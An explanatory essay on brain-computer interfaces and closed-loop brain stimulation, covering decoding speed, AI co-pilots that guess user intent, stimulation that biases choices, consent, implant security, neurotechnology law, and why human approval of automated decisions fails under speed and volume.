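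Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports that the participants needed as few as 30 sentences to calibrate the system. They have to recalibrate it before each use. Other teams are trying to avoid this. UC Davis describes a robotic arm whose decoder works for weeks without recalibration. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, has begun training its software on more than 50,000 hours of participants' recordings. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that the company moved a model from one participant to another while keeping 99 per cent of it unchanged.

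### Speed, errors and delay

BrainGate's faster participant typed 22 words a minute with 1.6 per cent of them wrong, or about one error every three minutes. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) gives the company's own figure of up to 40 words a minute for its participants. For speech, Neuralink is aiming for 140 words a minute, a conversational pace, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026).

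Earlier systems that decoded attempted speech were faster than BrainGate's keyboard but less accurate. Stanford University's *Brain chip helps voiceless patient communicate at 62 words per minute* describes one from 2023. Another from the same year reached 78 words a minute with a median error rate of 25 per cent, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. That is nearly 60 correct words a minute, but the listener has to work out which quarter of the words are wrong.

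Words per minute also doesn't measure delay. A system that waits for the end of a sentence can use later words to correct earlier ones, but at 60 words a minute, the listener waits ten seconds for a ten-word sentence. A system that speaks each word at once avoids that wait. The implant maker Paradromics reports a delay of 56 milliseconds at more than 200 bits a second, but that benchmark measures its hardware, not how fast a person can communicate.

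Few people have these implants. Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by November. Musk had forecast about a thousand patients by 2026, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*. In November, the US regulator let Neuralink begin a pivotal trial, the kind companies use to support an application for approval. The device is still experimental, as Silverman (2026) notes in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. China has approved an implant for some people with partial paralysis.

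### An AI co-pilot for a robotic arm

Electrodes in a cap can record brain activity without surgery, but the skull blurs the signal. To compensate, engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, added an AI co-pilot that uses camera images to estimate what the user is trying to do and helps to complete it. This approach, called shared autonomy, combines the person's signal and the AI's estimate of their goal into one action. UCLA's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes tests with four people, one of them paralysed from the waist down.

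In the first task, participants moved a cursor to eight targets and held it on each for half a second. The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports that, with the AI co-pilot, participants without paralysis hit targets at 2.1 times their unaided rate and the paralysed man hit them at 3.9 times his. In the second task, participants used a robotic arm to move four blocks to marked places. The paralysed man could not do this alone, but with the co-pilot he finished in about six and a half minutes.

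The supplement to *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), the research paper, also gives results for moving a single block.

| Participant | Successes without AI | Successes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed man | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| First person without paralysis | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Second | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Third | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

With the AI, the paralysed man still failed in two-thirds of his single-block attempts, although the review reports a 93 per cent success rate for him in the four-block task. That figure probably counts individual blocks, since he attempted the whole task only seven times, which can't produce a rate of 93 per cent. The four-block task also let him pick up a misplaced block and try again, whereas a single-block attempt ended as soon as he put the block down anywhere.

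Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis*, calls the study a preliminary proof of concept, with one patient and tasks unlike those of daily life. The researchers also tested two other paralysed people for a day but stopped because the decoder could not read their attempted leg movements well enough.

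### Whose action it is

A simple way to share control is to take a weighted average:

**movement = (1 − a) × person's signal + a × AI's guess**

If *a* is 0.8, the AI supplies most of the path. The action can still be just as much the person's own, as when a taxi driver picks the whole route to a destination the passenger chose. Who chose the goal matters more than who supplied the path, and the AI's guess at the goal can replace the person's choice.

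For example, a paralysed woman might have coffee and water in front of her. She has chosen coffee on 80 per cent of past mornings. Today she wants water, and her brain signal is three times as likely to occur when she wants water as when she wants coffee. The odds of water against coffee are then 0.2 × 3 to 0.8 × 1, so the AI puts the chance of water at 43 per cent and reaches for the coffee. This is the best guess from its data, but it overrides what she wants today because of what she chose in the past. If the AI then records the coffee as her choice, it will need a stronger signal for water tomorrow.

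A better decoder would help. If her signal were ten times as likely to mean water, the AI would put the chance of water at 71 per cent and fetch the right glass. When the odds are close, it could also ask her. The language model that turns "cat" into "car" has the same weakness, because it combines an unclear signal with what people usually want.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, argues that a person has not necessarily chosen to express what can be decoded from her brain. She may prepare a word and then decide not to say it, or silently read a sentence she disagrees with. Software that speaks for her must therefore let her select or confirm the words, which takes time. At 78 words a minute, a one-second confirmation after every word would cut the rate to 34. Confirming each ten-word sentence instead would cut it only to 69, but it is easier to approve a longer passage without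 checking it carefully.

Another solution is to let the person start each step. *Feasibility and safety of shared EEG/EOG and vision-guided autonomous whole-arm exoskeleton control*, from 2018, tested this with seven able-bodied men. They used brain or eye signals to start each step of drinking from a cup (reaching for it, grasping it, drinking, moving it back and releasing it), and a motorised arm support carried out the movement. They took about two seconds on average to start a step, which is reasonable for drinking but slow for quick reactions such as catching a falling glass.

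People also disagree about how much control a user gives up. Fernández thinks the UCLA system reduces mental effort without taking control away. Matt Angle warns in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that a co-pilot that does most of the moving takes away people's agency, and that nobody who can move would accept this permanently. Angle runs Paradromics, which sells a competing approach that uses more electrodes. A paralysed person might still want the AI to pour her coffee but prefer to move a paintbrush herself, even if she paints badly.

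### Acting before a person reports a decision

Software can detect a movement before a person completes it. In 2011, Stefan Haufe and colleagues tested 18 people in a driving simulator, using an EEG cap and sensors that measured muscle activity. When the car ahead braked suddenly, software could detect the driver's emergency braking 130 milliseconds earlier than it could from the pedal alone. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 3.6 metres in that time. The driver had already seen the hazard, so the software was detecting a fast reaction already under way rather than anticipating a deliberate decision.

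A Stanford experiment came closer to decoding a choice while it was still forming. Monkeys watched moving dots for less than two seconds and reported, when prompted, whether the dots were drifting left or right. An implant recorded 100 to 200 neurons every ten milliseconds, and software turned the activity into a number, positive for right and negative for left. When the researchers stopped the dots as the number reached its most extreme values, it predicted the monkey's answer about 98 per cent of the time, as Kubota explains in *Stanford researchers observe decision making in the brain*.

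Sometimes the number swung from one side to the other. When the researchers stopped the dots after such a swing, the new value predicted the answer almost as well, which suggests that the monkey had changed its mind. A machine that acted on the first value would have carried out a choice the monkey had since abandoned. The monkeys also had to wait for a prompt before they reported their choice, so the decoder may have detected decisions they had already made.

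People often confuse the two when they discuss Benjamin Libet's 1983 experiment. Libet asked participants to move a hand whenever they felt like it, and to note the position of a spot circling a clock face when they first felt the urge. Averaged over many movements, brain activity began to build up about half a second before the hand moved, but people reported the urge only about a fifth of a second before. Many readers concluded that the brain had decided before the person was aware of deciding, but Libet thought people could still veto the movement.

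Aaron Schurger and colleagues offered another explanation in 2012. Brain activity drifts up and down at random, and when nothing else prompts a movement, people may tend to move when the drift crosses a threshold. The early build-up in Libet's data would then be partly a product of looking only at moments that ended in movement, and the decision would come late. Similarly, if someone recorded the height of the sea but kept only the seconds before each wave that came over a wall, the average would show the water rising, even though many similar rises never reached the top. The model fitted the brain recordings well, but researchers still argue about what the build-up represents.

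This matters for any machine that acts on such a signal. Imagine that a build-up precedes 90 per cent of a woman's movements but also appears in 5 per cent of the seconds when she does not move. If she moves once a minute, the machine will predict 54 of her 60 movements in an hour, but it will also respond 177 times when she is not about to move. Even a correct prediction may come too early, because people can change their minds. In a 2016 experiment by Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues, participants could still cancel a movement until about a fifth of a second before it began.

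### Groups weighted by brain signals

A collaborative brain-computer interface combines the brain signals of several people to improve a group decision. In the simplest version, software estimates each member's confidence and gives more weight to the votes of confident members. If two people vote "target" with weights of 0.3 and 0.2, and a third votes "no target" with a weight of 0.9, the group's decision is "no target". Researchers hope that brain signals will reveal doubts that people ignore or do not report.

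Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, tested whether this could protect a group from bad AI advice. Seventeen people in electrode caps watched a simulated drone flight in poor light and had 2.5 seconds to judge whether each object was a target. An AI gave its advice by colouring a marker, either immediately or after roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds.

| Measure | Instant advice | Delayed advice |
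|---|---|---|
| How often the AI was right | 78% | 90% |
| People's accuracy when the AI was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| People's accuracy when the AI was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| Simulated teams of eight when the AI was wrong | 74.2% | 100% |

Baker and colleagues conclude that instant advice caused "blind compliance", while the delay gave people time to form their own view. That is plausible. The two AIs also differed in reliability, but this probably does not explain the result, because the less reliable AI should, if anything, have made people more wary.

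Alternatively, some people may have answered before the delayed advice appeared. The team results offer some support for this. If eight people were each right 61 per cent of the time and made independent errors, a simple majority vote would be right only about 73 per cent of the time. The simulated teams weighted votes by response time, and if faster answers counted for more, the teams may have relied mainly on members who had not yet seen the advice. A designer could still use that effect by withholding advice until people have answered, as Kahn and colleagues did with the West Point cadets.

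Adding the brain signals raised the eight-person teams with instant advice from 74.2 to 81.8 per cent. With delayed advice, it raised four-person teams from 85.9 to 92.8 per cent. Besides measuring confidence, the software decoded its own answer from each person's brain activity and gave that answer half the weight. If a woman pressed "target" with a weight of 0.4 and the software decoded "no target" with a weight of 0.9, her vote would add 0.2 to "target" and 0.45 to "no target", so it would count against the answer she gave.

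These results are a weak basis for building such a system. The 17 people never worked together, and the 11.7 million team decisions in the analysis only recombine their individual answers, so the very small error margins mean little. One passage of the paper also describes the blocks of trials as differing in workload, not in the AI's speed.

### Whether faster interfaces let people keep up with AI

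Musk wants implants to do much more than help paralysed people type. He has argued since at least 2017 that people think far faster than they can speak or type, so they will fall behind as AI improves. He thinks an implant that bypassed the mouth and hands would let them exchange information with AI quickly enough to keep some influence over it. Vance's *The Merge* describes the Silicon Valley version of this hope, in which human and artificial intelligence become one. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant* quotes Musk's 2024 prediction of implant data rates "vastly exceeding the world record by orders of magnitude".

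The argument depends on people thinking faster than they can express their thoughts. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister give reason to doubt this in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. They surveyed activities from typing to memory tasks and found that people make choices at only about 10 bits a second. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that each letter of ordinary English carries only about one bit because the language is so predictable. At that rate, a very fast typist at 120 words a minute produces roughly 10 bits a second.

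By the same count, BrainGate's faster participant produces about 1.8 bits a second, and 140 words a minute would be about 12 bits a second. Implants could therefore get much faster before they reach the speed of ordinary speech, but may gain little beyond it. Jiang reports that Zheng and Meister joke that typing through an advanced Neuralink may end up as fast as making a phone call.

Some objections to the estimate concern what it leaves out. Angle calculates that describing the rough position of 14 joints ten times a second takes about 465 bits a second. In a game he imagines, a player shoots a basketball left for a picture of a cat and right for a dog. The choice takes one bit, but making the shot, which is most of the fun, takes far more. He also argues that an interface may need to record a great deal of brain activity to extract a few bits, just as a speed camera needs a detailed photograph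 to read a number plate. These are good reasons to build implants with more electrodes, but they do not show that people can make decisions faster.

Zheng and Meister's estimate of 10 bits a second is also uncertain. Angle puts speech at about 40 bits a second, and Neuralink says one participant exceeded 10 with a cursor in his first week. The objection to the estimate that matters most for Musk's argument is that every estimate comes from people using their natural bodies, so it cannot rule out faster thought inside the brain. Jiang accepts that this is an open question but expects gains to shrink as bandwidth grows, because people still have to form each new goal. Nobody has yet recorded a person making meaningful choices at hundreds of bits a second, and even 40 would be only four times Zheng and Meister's estimate.

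Faster output from the brain would also do little for oversight. The nurse with the faulty insulin pump needed nine minutes to notice the problem, understand it, choose and act. An implant that read her decision instantly would save at most the last minute. Someone who already knows what she wants, such as an engineer directing ten AI agents, could use it to give instructions and corrections sooner, but she would still have to take in what the agents had done. To do that faster than she can read or listen, she would need an implant that sends information into her brain by stimulating it.

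## Implants that stimulate the brain before a person has deliberated

For decades, surgeons have implanted devices that send electric current into the brain, mostly to treat movement disorders. In deep brain stimulation, thin wires connect a battery-powered stimulator, usually in the chest, to a small area deep in the brain. According to Medtronic's *Groundbreaking study published in the Journal of the American Medical Association* (2025), the company has treated more than 200,000 people this way since 1987. Older devices deliver the same pulses day and night until someone changes the settings. Closed-loop devices measure brain activity and adjust the current by themselves, so the current can take effect before the patient has considered whether she wants it.

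### What stimulation can produce

The effect depends on where the current goes. Current in the part of the cortex that handles touch can make a paralysed man feel pressure on a finger. In 2021 Sharlene Flesher and colleagues linked such stimulation to sensors on a robotic hand. With this sense of touch, the man controlling the hand took a median of 10.2 seconds to complete tasks with objects, compared with 20.9 seconds without it. Current in the visual cortex produces spots of light, even in some people who have been blind for years, and current in the motor cortex can make a limb move.

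Stimulation can also change mood within seconds. In 1999 Boulos-Paul Bejjani and colleagues described a 65-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease whose doctors stimulated a spot two millimetres below the one where the current relieved her symptoms. She began to cry and said she no longer wanted to live. Her despair lifted less than 90 seconds after the doctors switched the current off.

In 2013 Josef Parvizi and colleagues stimulated a different area in two people with epilepsy. Both felt that a challenge was coming and were determined to get through it, and one compared this to driving towards a storm. The current seems to have produced the feeling, which the patient then described with an image from their own mind.

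### Whether an implant can deliver advice

No published experiment appears to have put a belief or a verbal recommendation directly into someone's mind. Some devices come close by using the senses. A cochlear implant turns speech into electrical current that stimulates the hearing nerve, so an AI assistant on a phone can already talk to the wearer through the implant. The wearer hears a voice and can disagree with it, as with any other voice.

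Researchers have also sent people's yes-or-no recommendations to another person's brain without an implant. In a 2019 experiment at the University of Washington, two people watched a game like Tetris and decided whether a third, who could not see where the falling block had to land, should rotate it. A magnetic coil outside the head made the third person see a flash of light for "rotate" and no flash for "don't". The flash meant "rotate" only because everyone had agreed on it beforehand. The five groups made the right move about 81 per cent of the time.

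Michael Beauchamp and colleagues went further in 2020 by stimulating one point after another on the visual cortex to trace letter shapes, as a finger might on someone's palm. Participants recognised up to 86 shapes a minute, although from a small set. A better version could presumably spell out advice such as "take the job", but the person would still have to read it.

Delivering "take the job" as a thought would be much harder. Researchers would first have to find the pattern of activity that carries this meaning in one woman's brain. The pattern is probably spread over many areas and tied to what she knows about the job, her debts and her son. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on MIT's website, mentions software that can roughly reconstruct the meaning of language from brain scans, but recognising a pattern this way does not enable researchers to create it.

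An implant would then have to produce the pattern in the right neurons. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, whereas today's larger implants have around a thousand electrodes. Each pulse also activates many neighbouring neurons, whatever their role. Finally, the woman would have to accept the thought as her own. If it conflicted with everything else she believed about the job, she might dismiss it, as people dismiss other unwanted thoughts.

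An implant could influence her decision without any of this, perhaps just by making one option feel slightly better or by making her decide sooner.

### Adaptive stimulation for Parkinson's disease

In many people with Parkinson's disease, beta activity, a brain rhythm of about 13 to 30 cycles a second, gets stronger when symptoms are bad and weaker when medication is working. Medtronic's adaptive system adjusts the current it delivers based on this rhythm or a slightly slower one. The company announced European approval on 13 January 2025 (Medtronic, 2025) and American approval on 24 February.

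Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues (2024), in *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy*, describe how the slower of its two modes works:

1. The implanted wires measure the strength of the rhythm.
2. The software compares it with an upper and a lower threshold.
3. Above the upper threshold, the current gradually rises. Below the lower one, it gradually falls. In between, it stays the same.
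4. The device measures again.

In the slower mode, raising the current takes about two and a half minutes, and lowering it takes about five. The faster mode has one threshold and can move the current between its lowest and highest permitted levels in 250 milliseconds, about as long as a person takes to press a button after seeing a light. The clinician sets the thresholds and both limits. In earlier studies the current could fall to zero, and some patients' symptoms came back, so in this trial clinicians set a minimum current that still controlled symptoms.

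*Superintelligence, Superintimate* describes reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, as the dominant approach to adaptive stimulation, and warns that such software could gradually drift from the behaviour its makers tested. The system in this trial was much simpler, since it applied thresholds that a clinician had chosen. But it can still respond to the wrong signal, such as electrical noise from the heart in the recording, and raise the current when the patient's symptoms are mild. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease*, which followed eight patients, reports that similar false signals caused wrong adjustments. Six of the eight nevertheless chose to stay on adaptive stimulation.

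The main trial enrolled 68 people who were already doing well on constant stimulation. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025), by Helen Bronte-Stewart and colleagues, reports that 91 per cent of those in the slower mode and 79 per cent in the faster one met its goal. The goal was to lose less than two hours a day of "on-time", the hours when symptoms are under control without troublesome involuntary movements. The researchers chose the two-hour threshold after the fact.

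According to Medtronic, 44 of the 45 people who tried adaptive stimulation for 30 days chose to keep it, and those in the slower mode reported 1.3 more good hours a day than before. The patients knew which treatment they were getting, so hope may account for some of the improvement. All but one of the side effects from stimulation cleared up while clinicians were still adjusting the settings, and the device caused no serious problems during the longer follow-up. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, a review, still describes the long-term evidence as limited.

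### Responsive stimulation for epilepsy

NeuroPace makes the RNS System, a closed-loop implant for epilepsy. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it on 14 November 2013 for adults whose seizures resist medication and start in one or two known places in the brain, according to the agency's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013). The stimulator sits in the skull, with wires leading to those places.

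*Closed-loop Neurostimulation* (Sun and Morrell, 2014) explains how the device detects abnormal brain activity. One method compares how jagged the brain signal has been over a short period, such as the past second, with how jagged it has been over the past several minutes. If the difference crosses a threshold set by the doctor, the device delivers a burst of current, usually lasting a tenth or a fifth of a second, and then goes back to measuring.

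Most patients received stimulation 600 to 2,000 times a day, for a total of less than five minutes. If the device asked for approval each time, it would interrupt the patient every 43 seconds to 2.4 minutes, day and night. The doctor can review stored recordings later, but nobody can tell whether a particular burst was necessary. The device responds to patterns that sometimes lead to a seizure, and nobody can know whether one would have followed without the stimulation. Doctors therefore have to judge the device by how many seizures the patient has over months.

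In the main trial, surgeons implanted the device in 191 people, and the researchers left it switched off in about half of them. Over 12 weeks, seizures fell by 37.9 per cent in the group receiving stimulation and by 17.3 per cent in the group that did not, so only about 20 percentage points of the improvement can be credited to the stimulation. *Epilepsy and Neuromodulation* adds that the share of "responders", normally defined as patients whose seizures fall by at least half, did not differ between the groups in this phase.

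Later results look better. *Responsive Neurostimulation for Seizure Control* reports a median reduction in seizures of 53 per cent after two years and 75 per cent after nine. But by then every patient could receive stimulation, so there was no comparison group, and patients who did badly may have been more likely to drop out. *Nine-year prospective efficacy and safety of brain-responsive neurostimulation for focal epilepsy* (2020) rates its evidence as Class IV, the lowest grade on the scale neurologists use.

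It is also uncertain how the treatment works. *Clinical trials of surgical neuromodulation therapies for epilepsy* (Piper and Tisdall, 2026) cites evidence that frequent stimulation may gradually change the network that produces seizures instead of stopping them one at a time. If so, the exact timing of each burst may matter less than the name "responsive" suggests, and a device that stimulated on a schedule might do nearly as well.

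Sun and Morrell, who worked for NeuroPace, report that side effects were about as common with the current on as with it off, and that tests showed no decline in mood or thinking. The surgery also has risks. *Post-Traumatic, Drug-Resistant Epilepsy and Review of Seizure Control Outcomes* reports that in a trial of a different epilepsy implant, which was not closed-loop, 9.1 per cent of 109 participants had an infection and 18.2 per cent had tingling or similar sensations.

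NeuroPace has applied for approval to treat another form of epilepsy, in which seizures involve both sides of the brain from the start. In July 2026 the regulator told the company that the application was not approvable in its current form and asked for more evidence, although the most severe seizures had fallen by a median of 77 per cent after 18 months (NeuroPace, 2026).

Researchers have begun to use the same approach for mood. In 2021 Katherine Scangos and colleagues described a woman with severe depression whose implant delivered six seconds of current whenever it detected a pattern of brain activity linked to her symptoms. Her depression improved quickly, but she was only one patient. Such a device is closer to influencing choices than one that stops a tremor, because someone in a better mood may accept an invitation she would otherwise have turned down, though she may have hoped the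 treatment would do that.

### How a small push can change a choice

Psychologists often model a quick choice between two options as a running total that starts at zero. Evidence for the first option raises the total, evidence for the second lowers it, and random noise moves it in either direction. The person chooses the first option if the total reaches +a and the second if it reaches −a.

**chance of reaching the upper bound = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2va ÷ s²))**

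Here v is the average push towards the upper bound and s is the amount of noise. If a and s are both 1, the chance of reaching the upper bound is 50 per cent with no push and 73 per cent with a push of 0.5. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real implant.

The same push has much less effect on someone with strong reasons against the option. If her evidence alone set v at −2, adding 0.5 would raise her chance of choosing the option only from about 2 to 5 per cent.

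Taking longer to decide does not necessarily help. If an undecided woman is careful and waits for the total to reach 2 instead of 1, the push now gives the favoured option an 88 per cent chance, because she counts it as evidence for as long as she deliberates. To correct for it, she would have to notice it or find evidence that the push does not affect. The model was designed for choices that take a second or two, so it may not fit a decision about a job, but a steady bias in how an option feels could plausibly work similarly.

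In 1990 Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome produced such a bias in monkeys, using the same kind of moving-dots task as the Stanford decoding experiment. They stimulated small groups of neurons that normally respond to one direction of movement, and the monkeys then reported that direction more often. In the model, the stimulation increased v. The monkeys could not report whether they saw the dots differently or felt drawn to one answer.

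Stimulation can also affect how long people take to decide. In 2007 Michael Frank and colleagues had people with Parkinson's disease learn which of several symbols tended to win, then choose between pairs of them. Some choices were hard because both symbols had usually won. People normally slow down for a hard choice, but these patients sped up when their deep brain stimulators were on.

One explanation is that stimulation prevented the brain from raising its bounds when the options were close. In the model, if v is 0.5, lowering the bound from 1 to 0.5 cuts the average decision time by about 73 per cent, and the better-supported option wins 62 per cent of the time instead of 73. The patients' haste was a side effect of treating their movement problems.

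Someone could also try to bias choices deliberately. In 2014 John Arsenault and colleagues stimulated part of the brain's reward system in monkeys when one of two pictures appeared, and the monkeys came to prefer that picture. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* goes too far in claiming that the step from treating mood to "nudging" people has "no practical obstacles". The Parkinson's and epilepsy devices do not detect what the patient is looking at, and their wires are in places chosen for treatment. An advertiser would need an implant in the reward system and a camera or an assistant to identify the product. Both parts exist separately, but there is no evidence that anyone has combined them to sell something.

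### Feeling in control

A patient might feel that she made a movement herself even when a machine started it for her. Shunichi Kasahara, Jun Nishida and Pedro Lopes tested something similar in 2019, using electrodes on the skin to contract participants' muscles. Participants had to tap as soon as they saw a signal. When the current arrived 160 milliseconds after the signal, they reacted about 80 milliseconds faster than they could alone, yet they still largely felt that they had made the movement themselves. That feeling was weaker when the stimulation came earlier.

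The machine in this experiment started movements that people were already about to make. It didn't choose the movements or act on the brain, but the experiment shows that people can feel in control of a movement that a machine started.

Stimulating the brain can separate the feeling of moving from the movement itself. In 2009 Michel Desmurget and colleagues stimulated the brains of seven patients who were awake during surgery. Current in one area gave patients a strong desire to move, and when the researchers increased it, the patients believed they had moved although their muscles stayed still. Current in another area made their limbs or mouths move, but the patients firmly denied having moved.

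People may also invent reasons for what stimulation makes them do. In the 1960s, the Spanish neuroscientist José Delgado described a patient who turned his head and looked around whenever the current was on. When asked why, the patient gave explanations such as "I am looking for my slippers". This is an old account of one patient, and he was explaining a crude movement rather than a decision such as which job to take. Even so, if a patient says a decision felt like her own, that is weak evidence that her implant did not influence it. A better test would compare her choices with the stimulation on and off, without telling her which was which.

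### Consent and refusal

A patient with a closed-loop implant cannot consent to each pulse, so she has to consent to the rule that triggers it. To do so, she needs to know what the device measures, how far it can change the current and what side effects it may have on her judgement. An air defence crew also approves a rule in advance when it sets its system to automatic, but the implant, unlike the air defence system, may change the judgement its user needs to decide whether to keep using it.

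Dutch doctors faced this problem with a 62-year-old man, whose case Albert Leentjens and colleagues published in 2004. Stimulation relieved his severe Parkinson's disease but made him manic, and he ran up large debts. Without it, he was mentally competent but too disabled to care for himself. The doctors switched the stimulator off and asked him to choose. He chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. This was probably the best available way to ask him, though he chose while suffering from the symptoms that stimulation would relieve.

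Patients can refuse stimulation later. Someone with the RNS System can hold a magnet over the implant to stop the current, and people with Parkinson's implants usually have a handheld control. But switching off a Parkinson's implant can bring severe symptoms back within minutes or hours, so a patient who turns it off because of its effect on her mood may lose the ability to walk. She would be freer to refuse if she could return to constant stimulation at a familiar setting. The earlier version of *Superintelligence, Superintimate* recommends this kind of fallback, along with software updates that clinicians can reverse.

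Consent would also mean less if people gave it under pressure. An employer could offer pilots an implant that keeps them alert and then promote only those who accept it.

### Hacking and abandoned patients

Doctors adjust many implants by radio, and attackers might be able to do the same. In 2016 Laurie Pycroft and colleagues called this danger "brainjacking". An attacker could switch off the stimulator or drain its battery without knowing much about the patient. Someone who knew where the wires were might also cause pain or alter mood and impulse control. In 2018 Eduard Marin and colleagues worked out the radio protocol of a commercial neurostimulator and showed that an attacker nearby could send it commands. There is no publicly documented case of such an attack on a patient.

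A cap on the current would limit the damage only if an attacker could not remove it by changing the software, so it would be safer to build the cap into the hardware. Since 2023, American law has required makers of new connected medical devices to have a plan for finding and fixing security flaws, but such a plan works only while the company is in business.

Rita Leggett, an Australian with epilepsy, had an implant made by NeuroVista that warned her when a seizure was likely but did not stimulate her brain. She decided whether to take medication, so she had much more time to deliberate than the RNS System allows. The implant worked so well for her that she came to think of it as part of herself. When NeuroVista ran out of money and failed in 2013, doctors removed the implant, although she had tried to buy it.

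The American company Second Sight stopped supporting its artificial vision implants around 2020. The implants stimulated the retina, not the brain, but more than 350 people were left with hardware in their eyes that might fail and nobody would repair. Regulators could require companies to set aside money for repairs and removal before they implant anything, and to release the technical details if they close.

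### Laws on neurotechnology

UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It covers devices that change brain activity as well as those that record it. It calls for explicit consent and protection of freedom of thought, advises against non-therapeutic use in children, and warns against monitoring employees' brains to measure productivity.

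Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect "brain activity and the information derived from it", as *Superintelligence, Superintimate* translates the text. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data its headset had collected from former senator Guido Girardi. The case concerned recording, so it did not settle how the amendment would apply to a device that influences its user.

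American laws and proposals also focus on data. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024. The MIND Act, which three Democratic senators introduced in September 2025, would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study how companies use such data and to recommend protections. A company could obey every rule about storing a patient's brain signals and still use those signals to push her towards a sponsor's product.

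The European Union's AI Act deals with influence more directly. It bans AI systems that use techniques beyond a person's awareness to distort her behaviour in ways that cause significant harm, and its preamble mentions interfaces between machines and the brain. But steering someone into buying a slightly worse phone might not count as significant harm, even if it happened to a million people.

Supporters of "neurorights" think existing human rights leave gaps like this one. They want new rights to mental privacy, to mental integrity and to keep one's thoughts one's own. The legal scholar Christoph Bublitz argues that most of these rights are poorly defined and that courts could do more with the existing right to freedom of thought. Joseph Fins, an American medical ethicist, warns that Chile's approach could obstruct research that might help people with severe brain injuries, many of whom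 cannot consent for themselves.

Fins's warning is a good reason to write exceptions for treatment, and Bublitz is probably right that a new name adds little by itself. But freedom of thought is so broad a principle that a court applying it to an implant would still have to decide how much bias to allow. Stimulation for depression is meant to change how a patient feels about her options, so a ban on all influence would ban the treatment. A narrower rule could forbid using an implant for any purpose the patient has not agreed to, and require the maker to keep records that an outside auditor can check.

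## Why human approval fails under speed and volume, and what works better

An epilepsy implant can deliver 2,000 bursts of current a day, and nobody expects the patient to approve each one. In many other settings, a rule still requires a person to approve everything a machine proposes, however much that is. How well this works depends on how many of the machine's errors the person catches:

**errors passed = proposals × error rate × (1 − share caught)**

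In a hypothetical office, staff review proposals from software that is wrong 5 per cent of the time. In 1,000 proposals there are 50 errors, and if the reviewers catch 80 per cent of them, 10 get through. If the same staff have to review 10,000 proposals in the same time, they face 500 errors and have a tenth of the time for each proposal. If they now catch only 30 per cent of the errors, 350 get through, which is 35 times as many as before from ten times the volume. If they had still caught 80 per cent, only 100 would have got through, so the other 250 are due to weaker checking.

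### Too little time and nothing to check against

People sometimes approve software's decisions too quickly to have reviewed them. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) reported that doctors at the American health insurer had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had compared each diagnosis with a list of approved tests and treatments, and the doctors signed off on the results in batches. Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. If the average is right, the doctors can't have read the patients' files.

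More time helps only if the reviewer has something to check the proposal against, and the officers who approved the strike on the school in Minab apparently had nothing. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a deeper version of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers often automate a decision because a computer can weigh more facts than a person can, and do it faster. The operator supervising the computer then has what Bainbridge called "an impossible task", because they cannot redo its work in time and can only judge whether the answer looks plausible.

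An AI's explanation may not help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A traveller can easily check "take the 8.14, which arrives at 8.50" against a timetable. An officer told that a man is 87 per cent likely to be a militant, based on his phone calls and movements, would have to repeat most of the investigation to check that claim.

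Links to outside sources look more promising. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a question-answering experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when the AI listed its sources. But the AI did not explain how the sources supported its answers, so users had to open them to find out.

### Rare errors and lost practice

People miss more errors when errors are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered images for a tool, a task like screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did.

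Better software can still reduce the number of errors that reach the public, even if it makes reviewers less attentive. If engineers cut the error rate in the invented office from 5 to 0.5 per cent, and the bored reviewers catch 50 per cent of errors instead of 80, then 25 errors in 10,000 proposals get through instead of 100. That is a fourfold reduction, compared with the tenfold improvement in the software. However, the reviewers are also now worse at catching a new kind of error that the engineers did not foresee.

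Bainbridge pointed out that supervising a machine also erodes the skills a person needs to take over from it. Operators who rarely control a plant by hand get worse at it, yet they have to take control when something has gone wrong and the job is hardest. She concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. The evidence on whether doctors lose skill when they use AI in colonoscopy is less clear.

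In 2009, for example, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. They put the plane into a stall and did not recover. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot switched off, killing all 228 people aboard.

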